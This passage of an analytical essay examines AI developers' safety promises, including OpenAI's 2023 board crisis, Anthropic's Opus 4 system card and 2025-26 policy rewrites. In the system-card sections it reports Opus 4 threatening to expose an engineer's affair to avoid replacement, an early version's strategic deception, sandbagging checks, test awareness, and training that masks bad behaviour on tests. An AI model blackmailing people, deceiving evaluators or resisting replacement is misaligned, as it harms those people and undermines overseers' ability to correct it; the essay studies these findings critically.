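OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the model's risks in some detail, including the harmful answers that early versions gave. CSET thought that researchers had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry out their own products. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot until another company released something similar. CSET judged that Anthropic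 had shown its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" and had made its promises more credible by giving up possible revenue.

Amodei later gave a similar account of the delay. According to NDTV, he said on a podcast that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back because a release might have pressured other companies to race without proper safety checks. By waiting, Anthropic gave up an early lead in the market.

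Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is better evidence of caution than a system card, since a careless company would have been less willing to give up the lead. The evidence is still limited, because outsiders can confirm that Claude came out in March 2023 but not how close to ready it was in 2022. Anthropic's stated reason also explains the wait before ChatGPT's release better than the months afterwards, when the race had already started. And an observer who gives Anthropic credit for its delay should also give OpenAI some credit for holding GPT-4 for six months.

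The delay also led some people to expect more than Anthropic had promised in writing. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as better than GPT-4 on standard tests, several observers were surprised because they had understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They based this mostly on impressions from conversations with Amodei. Others replied that Anthropic had never made such a commitment. The two sides could not settle whether the company had broken its word because there was no published text to consult.

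### The board removes Altman

Helen Toner, who also sat on OpenAI's board, wrote the CSET report with two co-authors. *The New York Times* reported that Altman complained to her about it because he thought criticism from a director was damaging while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the report as an academic paper.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave the public no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner, left the board.

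There is little evidence that the board acted over some danger in OpenAI's technology, though many outsiders assumed it had, and the timing of the CSET report encouraged them to see the dispute as a fight over caution. Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out over the paper, but that the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him by then. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Altman said he should have handled his disagreement with a former director with more grace. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders could not verify its conclusions.

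The report probably had a modest effect on the dispute. Still, a mild public comparison with a competitor was enough to start a serious quarrel between a chief executive and a director whose job was to oversee him. The quarrel suggests that OpenAI's leadership cared a lot about how outsiders interpreted its conduct.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years, which was its most specific promise of the year. Compute, or computing power, is scarce and expensive, so keeping the promise would have been a real sacrifice for OpenAI.

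The promise included a number but was less exact than it sounded. If, to use invented figures, OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 400 two years later, 20 units would be 20% of the first total but only 5% of the second. OpenAI also didn't specify how much the team would get in any one year, so it could provide very little at first and still claim to be on schedule. Outsiders couldn't see the allocation at all.

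Outsiders learned about the team's trouble getting computing power after Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

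Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also defended the company's record of testing its systems and raising awareness of the risks. They did not publish figures for the team's share. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Less than one year of the four-year pledge had passed, so critics could not prove that OpenAI would have missed the total. But the refusals, if *Fortune*'s sources were right about them, are hard to reconcile with how most readers would have understood the pledge.

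### What employees add, and how they can mislead

Unlike Leike, many of his former colleagues could not speak freely. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from revealing that the agreements existed. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision on shares, and that it embarrassed him. *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that contained related terms. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their agreements.

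OpenAI had given former staff a strong financial reason to stay silent, so their silence was very weak evidence that all was well. Before this was known, an outsider might reasonably have taken it as a mildly good sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he did not know it would when he decided. His willingness to lose so much is good evidence that he believed what he said, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

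In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, support open criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not retaliate against staff who go public when other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

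The 2024 signatories mostly asked for the means to disclose problems and described few specific cases. Outsiders often can't check insiders' claims because employees have promised to keep the necessary details secret.

Employees also see only part of a company. A member of a safety team knows that the team was refused chips, but may not know how many product teams were also refused. People who leave angry are more likely to speak than people who leave content, and people who stay have jobs and shares to protect. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, less than two weeks after he resigned from OpenAI. He may well have gone there because of its approach to safety, but Anthropic also benefited from his criticism of OpenAI.

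Testimony from people with different interests helps to check earlier accounts of the events of 2023. Former OpenAI executives and directors testified about those events in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company came to trial. Sutskever said he had spent months gathering evidence about Altman before the board acted, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to them. This fits Toner's earlier claim that directors learned of the release on Twitter. But Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, as the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) noted, and Musk runs a competitor to OpenAI.

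The testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, is harder to discount. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that his statement was untrue. Murati now runs her own AI company, so she has an interest in the matter. But she also testified that in 2023 she had wanted Altman to stay, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and had feared that OpenAI would fall apart. She would probably have left that out if she only wanted to damage him.

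Gold and Delouya reported that when Altman was questioned about his honesty, he mostly asked the lawyer to point him to specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations. Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May, in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, that the jury had rejected Musk's suit. The case was about OpenAI's shift towards making a profit, so the verdict does not settle whose account of the safety review was right. Murati gave her account under oath two and a half years after the board dismissed Altman without offering the public a single example.

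## Published tests and company scorecards, 2025

Murati's account of a skipped safety review became public only because of a lawsuit. Most of what outsiders know about how developers test their models comes from the developers' own system cards, some of which were very long by 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released on 22 May 2025, runs to about 120 pages. One of the tests it describes made headlines, but a less famous one better shows how a test turns into a public claim.

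### From a test to a claim

Anthropic's safety framework required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological or similar weapon. The company calls these safeguards the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Anthropic tested for this danger indirectly, by giving groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

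The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each score by the control group's to get the "uplift", which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

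The numbers support that caution. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on the control group's score. If the true average were 20% rather than 25%, Opus 4's uplift would be 3.15, which is over the limit. No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5, because with the control group at 25%, even a perfect plan would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a raw gain of 0.8, was out of reach for the same reason. The trial could have cleared Opus 4 or left the question open, but it could not have shown that the model was dangerous.

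Anthropic set thresholds for several other biology tests, and crossing one did not always have the same consequence.

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4's result | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant risk | 2.53 | Too close to rule out ASL-3 |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules the danger out, over 80% rules it in | 83%, best of five tries | More concern |
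| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72%, over five tries | More concern |
| Virology questions with images | Match the experts' 22.1% | Above it | Little information, since the previous model also beat the experts |
| Questions on biological weapons | Beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Well below, but the marking is unreliable |

At Anthropic, one team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework made the final judgement on the results. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive to publish, though it shared the full assessment with outside testing partners. Readers can check the published arithmetic but must trust the company on the plans, the marking and the final judgement.

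### Why finding nothing proves less

A single success shows that a model can do a dangerous task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers wrote a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped too early. If a model succeeds on average once in 20 attempts, testers who try five times will see only failures 77% of the time, while a user who tries a hundred times will almost certainly succeed.

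Anthropic calls tests that aim to show a model is below a threshold "rule-out" evaluations, and tests that aim to show it has crossed one "rule-in" evaluations. Most of its tests were rule-out evaluations, which are easier to run. The reliability of a rule-out evaluation depends on the effort put into elicitation, or drawing out what the model can do. Anthropic used versions of the model without safeguards, supplied search and biology tools, studied failed attempts and rewrote its prompts. It also tested several versions from different points in training and gave decision-makers the scores from all of them.

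These precautions are sensible, but elicitation can still produce unexpected results. On the first virology task, the versions without safeguards did worse than the ordinary ones. A tester who tested only the versions without safeguards would have underestimated the model.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic read samples of Opus 4's written reasoning during the dangerous-capability tests and saw no sign that it was strategically hiding its abilities. In one test, which asked for detailed instructions for making influenza virus, the reasoning included plans to give less detailed answers in about 2% of cases, on the grounds that the information was harmful. Anthropic also found that the model's written reasoning often left out things that influenced its behaviour, so finding no sign of sandbagging there is only modest reassurance.

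Test results, good or bad, are harder to interpret when a model can tell a test from ordinary use. The model may behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it takes the scene for fiction and the story seems to call for a villain. Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably undergoing safety testing. Anthropic searched 414 transcripts from its automated audits for signs of such awareness, but this kind of search can only find awareness that the model puts into words. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute in its later work on Anthropic's Mythos, have the same problem, because their independence doesn't make a staged scene more convincing.

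### The blackmail test

In the test that made the news, Anthropic had Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon shut the model down and replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

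Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models had also used blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic wrote that extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. It also wrote that the model nearly always acted openly.

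Blackmail happened in 84% of runs of one scene that Anthropic had carefully built. Anthropic called it rare because it seldom happened across all the situations the company tried. To estimate how often Opus 4 would blackmail a real person, we would also need to know how often real users create a similar situation, and nobody had measured that.

The test is still important. Anthropic didn't tell Opus 4 to blackmail anybody. People who worry about AI had long argued that a system pursuing almost any goal might resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal if it is off. Outsiders could now read about and discuss at least one situation in which a model on sale would threaten a person to avoid being replaced. The test is good evidence that such behaviour is possible, but it is of very little use for estimating how likely it is.

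Blackmail also wasn't peculiar to Claude. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which Anthropic tested models from several companies in similar scenarios. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its competitors had the same problem, but its own model tied for the worst score. Opus 4 scored 84% in one version of the scenario and 96% in another, which is a reason not to read much into any single percentage.

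### What the headlines did with it

Reporters had to fit a fictional company, an instruction about goals and a forced choice into a few words. Some headlines dropped all three.

| Headline | What a reader would take from it |
|---|---|
| "Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail" | The model can do this |
| "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" | The model generally does this |
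| "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced" | The model did this to somebody |
| "New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down" | The model will do this to you |

Of the three headlines, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is the most defensible. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* presents a simulation as if it had happened to a real engineer. Shibu's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (2025), in *Entrepreneur*, predicts that the model will blackmail the reader. The article mentions the 84% figure and the test scenario, but that figure applies only to a scenario in which the model has no other way to survive.

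The articles often explained the test better than their headlines did. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* said that the company was fictional, that the model had only two options, and that it preferred ethical ones when it had more choices. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) described the test as "fictional and highly contrived".

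The ASL-3 decision also lost its main qualification in press coverage. Anthropic had determined only that it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for dangerous biological help. Axios reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it was classifying it at Level 3, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk'". This presented Anthropic's inability to rule out the danger as a finding that the model was dangerous. Companies that describe their precautions in numbered levels should probably expect this kind of reporting.

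### Testing until the model passes

Anthropic tested Opus 4 repeatedly during training, changed the training when it found problems, and tested again. This is normal engineering practice, but critics of the system card pointed out that it makes the final results weaker evidence of safety. A model adjusted until it passes may have become safe, or it may have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests.

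Passing a set of safety tests is informative if a company tests one model, but less so if it tests several versions and releases whichever one passes. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests ten unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Real versions of a model resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

Outside testing helped little here because the testers had seen a different version. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, to examine an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any leading model it had previously studied, and advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic replied that the early version had a serious flaw that made it obey harmful instructions too readily. The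 company had since reduced the problem, partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. It also noted that Apollo had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of the tests.

Anthropic believed the finished model behaved about as well as others on the market, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version. The company deserves credit for publishing a warning it could have withheld. The most useful next step would have been to let Apollo repeat its tests on the final version and publish the results in the same document.

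Researchers who worked on Anthropic's assessment told critics that they had mostly searched for new ways to provoke bad behaviour, rather than running a fixed list of tests that a model could learn. They said they had not trained Opus 4 specifically against the blackmail scenario because they did not understand the cause and thought a narrow patch would be worse than none. They also said they had never meant the assessment to prove that the model was safe. They justified its release mainly on the grounds that it was too weak to cause a catastrophe, and accepted that a more capable model could defeat their methods.

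The reply about blackmail is convincing, since a company selecting hard for a good result would not have published the 84% figure. The last concession matters more for the future. If a model is safe to release because it is weak, that argument will no longer hold as models improve.

Anthropic later produced direct evidence on the critics' main point. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented scenes that resembled the blackmail test but showed the assistant behaving well. The average rate of bad behaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing somebody for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

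But training on scenes close to the tests did not improve the model's behaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky, because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Training on very different examples, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate just as far with about a tenth of the material used to reach 3%, and led to better results on a broader assessment. So a developer can improve a test score by fixing the underlying problem or by hiding it, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

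Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's own score means little, because Anthropic had trained it and Sonnet 4.5, but no other released models, on scenes resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The later models' perfect scores are better evidence, although the blackmail scene was famous by then and recent web pages in their training data may have described it.

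Kutasov and colleagues also attribute the original behaviour to Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of a model using tools such as email. When given the fictional company's emails, the model seems to have treated them as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In a related sabotage test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scene was not called Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs made blackmail and similar conduct less frequent.

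This partly supports the people who called the test contrived, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. As The Next Web (2026) pointed out, the engineer who receives the threat is no better off if the model was only playing a part. Companies were already giving models access to real email accounts, where a model that acts as if it were in a thriller could do serious damage.

### Missing and late system cards

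Anthropic released a 120-page system card with Claude Opus 4, which critics could draw on, while critics of some competitors had no such document. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that Google and OpenAI had both faced criticism in recent months because the cards for their latest models were late or missing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a model card, its name for a system card, in mid-April. Google explained that the first release was experimental. People were already using the model, however, and its risks did not depend on the label, though the label may be a fair description of an unfinished product. In 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish what its models could and could not do. The promise set no deadline, so critics could call the card late but could not easily show that Google had broken the promise.

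xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August. It had not signed the White House commitments. Its silence at launch was therefore less of a breach than Google's, but outsiders also had less reason to assume that the tests existed.

A missing card could mean that the company ran no tests, disliked the results, or had not finished writing them up. A late card removes some of the doubt, but unless the company dates its tests, readers still can't tell whether it ran them before the release, when they could have affected the decision to release, or afterwards, to answer complaints. A few weeks' delay at a company that usually publishes is mild evidence of haste. A missing card from a company with no record of publishing dangerous-capability tests is more worrying, because there is less reason to think the company ran the tests at all.

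The press coverage of Opus 4 may also have made developers less willing to publish bad results. Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail as often as Opus 4 in the June study, but Claude had already drawn alarming headlines because Anthropic had published its own bad result.

### How the two indices work

A reader who wants to compare companies can read all of their documents or use a scorecard compiled by somebody who has. Two well-known scorecards are available, but they measure different things.

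Stanford researchers launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. They score developers on 100 indicators, each of which covers whether the developer discloses a particular fact, such as the wages it pays the people who label its data.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but developers submitted reports |
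| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised indicators, with four companies new to the index |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first edition of the index, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the second. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the earlier progress has "deteriorated". The fall of 18 points may partly reflect changes to the index itself. The researchers had changed the questions, adding some on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They had also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

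Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Both companies were in the previous edition, so the addition of new companies can't explain these drops, but harder questions might explain part of them. The researchers could settle this by scoring the companies' 2024 documents against the 2025 questions. Meta also fell in rank, from first in 2023 to below average in 2025. That fall is easier to interpret because every company faced the same questions in 2025.

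The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes the other scorecard. For the second edition, released in July 2025, it collected public documents and survey answers from seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. Six outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. It kept the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. These are some of the results in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

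| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | A- | A- |
| OpenAI | C | C | B | C- | B |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- | C+ | D | B |
| xAI | D | F | D+ | C- | C+ |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | D- | D |
| Zhipu AI | F | F | D | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D | D+ | F |

The other two areas are safety frameworks and "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. No company scored above a D for those plans. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. One expert complained that even these companies usually failed to explain how a test related to a particular risk. The expert had "very low confidence" that the companies would detect dangerous capabilities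 in time.

The institute had published its first edition in December 2024. It changed the indicators and added DeepSeek for the second, so differences between the two do not reliably show a trend. It also warned that its standards suit Western companies better than Chinese ones. Chinese firms are less accustomed to publishing their own safety policies, and China already regulated advanced AI by law.

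### Safety or willingness to publish

The transparency index is meant to measure disclosure, not safety. A company could earn points by disclosing that it pays its data workers badly, and lose points by keeping an excellent security programme secret. Whom a company sells to also affects its score. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell to other businesses disclosed much more than the rest, and earned about five times as many points for facts about how they built their models. This may be because business customers ask for this information before they buy.

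The Future of Life Institute claims to assess safety, and its index combines test results with grades based on what companies disclosed. For current harms, it relied largely on tests that other organisations ran on the models, so a company could not improve those results by publishing more. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic in this area, though Anthropic came first overall. In most other areas, the experts could only grade what a company had revealed. One indicator under information sharing is whether the company cooperated with the institute's survey.

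xAI shows how much this matters. It came fourth, ahead of Meta, with overall scores of 1.23 and 1.06. Yet it got an F for risk assessment, where Meta got a D, and the two had the same grades for current harms, safety frameworks and existential safety. xAI owed its lead to governance and information sharing. If we convert the letter grades to the institute's numbers and leave out information sharing, the companies tie at 0.86. If we leave out governance as well, Meta leads by 0.90 to 0.65. The letters are rounded, so these figures are approximate, but xAI's rank clearly depends on how much credit a company should get for being open and well governed when it reports almost no testing for dangerous capabilities.

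The experts finished grading before xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. They had given the company a C+ for sharing information.

OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute counted this in its favour. The institute also noted that OpenAI had published the policy only after journalists revealed the company's restrictive exit agreements. Having the policy public still helps outsiders, but its publication is much weaker evidence of OpenAI's character than it would have been if the company had acted unprompted.

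Both indices are most useful as records of what each company discloses, which is the kind of information that helped players in the laboratory disclosure game. The overall grades are less useful because they combine outcomes, promises and paperwork in proportions few readers will check.

In June, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told California's governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the industry had "systemic opacity in key areas". Bommasani also helps to lead the transparency index, so this is not an independent finding. The report advised the state to "trust but verify", and recommended making companies publish more, protecting whistleblowers and giving legal protection to outside researchers who test models. A duty to publish would probably raise scores on both indices even if no company improved its tests. Outside testers could check whether the published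 results were true.

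## Safety policies rewritten, 2025 to 2026

An outside tester can hold a company to its promises only if they stay the same or the company makes clear what it has changed. By 2025 developers were revising their promises often. OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, Google DeepMind in September 2025, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta between February and April 2026. Since 2023, a central promise of Anthropic's policy had been to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped that promise in its rewrite.

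### The old promise and the new one

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that such a pause would cover both development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Later versions kept the pause but described more alternatives to it. The table compares version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) with version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

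| Version | Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready | Use interim measures that are just as strong or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights |
| 2.2 | A model in training is as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, which is not ready | "Pause training" until it is |
| 3.0 | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
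| 3.0 | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are as good |
| 3.0 | Any other situation | No promise to delay |

Version 3.0 defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would therefore not trigger a delay by itself. Anthropic promised to keep or improve its existing protections against that danger, whatever its competitors did.

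Critics read the rewrite as a retreat. Semafor's headline was "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", and Transformer's was "The end of voluntary pauses". The published texts support this reading, although the promise already had an exception in 2025. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 2.2 that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

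The rewrite still greatly changed what Anthropic must do when it is unsure about its competitors. Suppose it builds a highly capable model, can't yet make it safe, and doesn't know whether a competitor is one month behind or twelve. The old policy required it to hold back unless it found that somebody else was creating a serious danger, while the new one requires this only if it has clear evidence of a lead. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

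### Anthropic's reasons

In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) explained why it thought the old approach had stopped working. Its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, but this neither confirmed nor ruled out the danger. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that future models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against top-priority attacks by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

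Anthropic then argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the risk depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument may be right, but any developer can believe it is more responsible than its competitors and so make the same argument. It also depends on the assumption that a pause would not influence anybody else. Yet Anthropic credits its own first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If its example could do that, a pause might have some influence too, though a developer gives up far more by pausing than by publishing a document.

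The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker justification for the change. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was already supposed to treat a model with uncertain results as though it had crossed the threshold, as it did with Claude Opus 4. By the time it changed the policy, Anthropic expected this precaution to be a greater burden.

Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It considered this but decided it would undermine the intent of the policy. Openly dropping the promise was more honest. But Anthropic dropped it before it had required a long pause, so outsiders will never learn whether the company would have paused when pausing was expensive. It had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 and had never defined the higher levels in much detail.

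### What Anthropic offered instead

Anthropic promised more information in place of the general pause. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models and explaining whether their benefits justified that risk. It would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals it called public but not binding.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a non-binding goal of becoming, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It recorded the goal as achieved in October 2026. Anthropic assessed this itself, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date next to the result, so readers can see that Anthropic did not change the goal.

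Outside review is a stronger check, but Version 3.0 requires it only when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and omits information readers need to judge the risk. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that receives the company's safety reports, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

In November METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covering the part of the August report on the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A system card alone cannot provide this kind of evidence, in which an outside body with access to private data publicly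 disagrees with the company.

Readers could not fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review and wrote that the threshold looked "already" crossed.

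On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in an official filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its rate of progress rather than on current models, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

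The threshold had also changed. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in the productivity of researchers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a further update. Readers need to know which version applied before they can judge whether Anthropic crossed the threshold early or late.

Outsiders could not tell from the wording of version 3.0 whether Anthropic had to delay anything, even if they knew it had met the threshold. That depended on how close its competitors were and how good their protections were, which nobody outside those companies knows. Anthropic also made explicit in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, so its November 2026 delay does not by itself show that the policy required one.

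### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its promises depend on its competitors before Anthropic did. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares the old and new wording of several companies' frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It listed this change openly, but it did not list the removal of its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The new version kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation.

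In September 2025 Google DeepMind changed its safety policy to let its decision-makers consider how much risk a model added to what competitors were already creating. It also rewrote its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which had been progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version drops the number and replaces the dates with "historical rates". Google DeepMind described its definitions as "sharpened" in its announcement, which is hard to reconcile with this change.

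The safety policies of all three leading developers now included a clause that let the developer do less if another company did less. Each clause is understandable by itself, but together they mean that one careless company could weaken the promises of all three. Outsiders would also have to judge a company's restraint partly by how its competitors behaved.

### Counting the changes that companies did not mention

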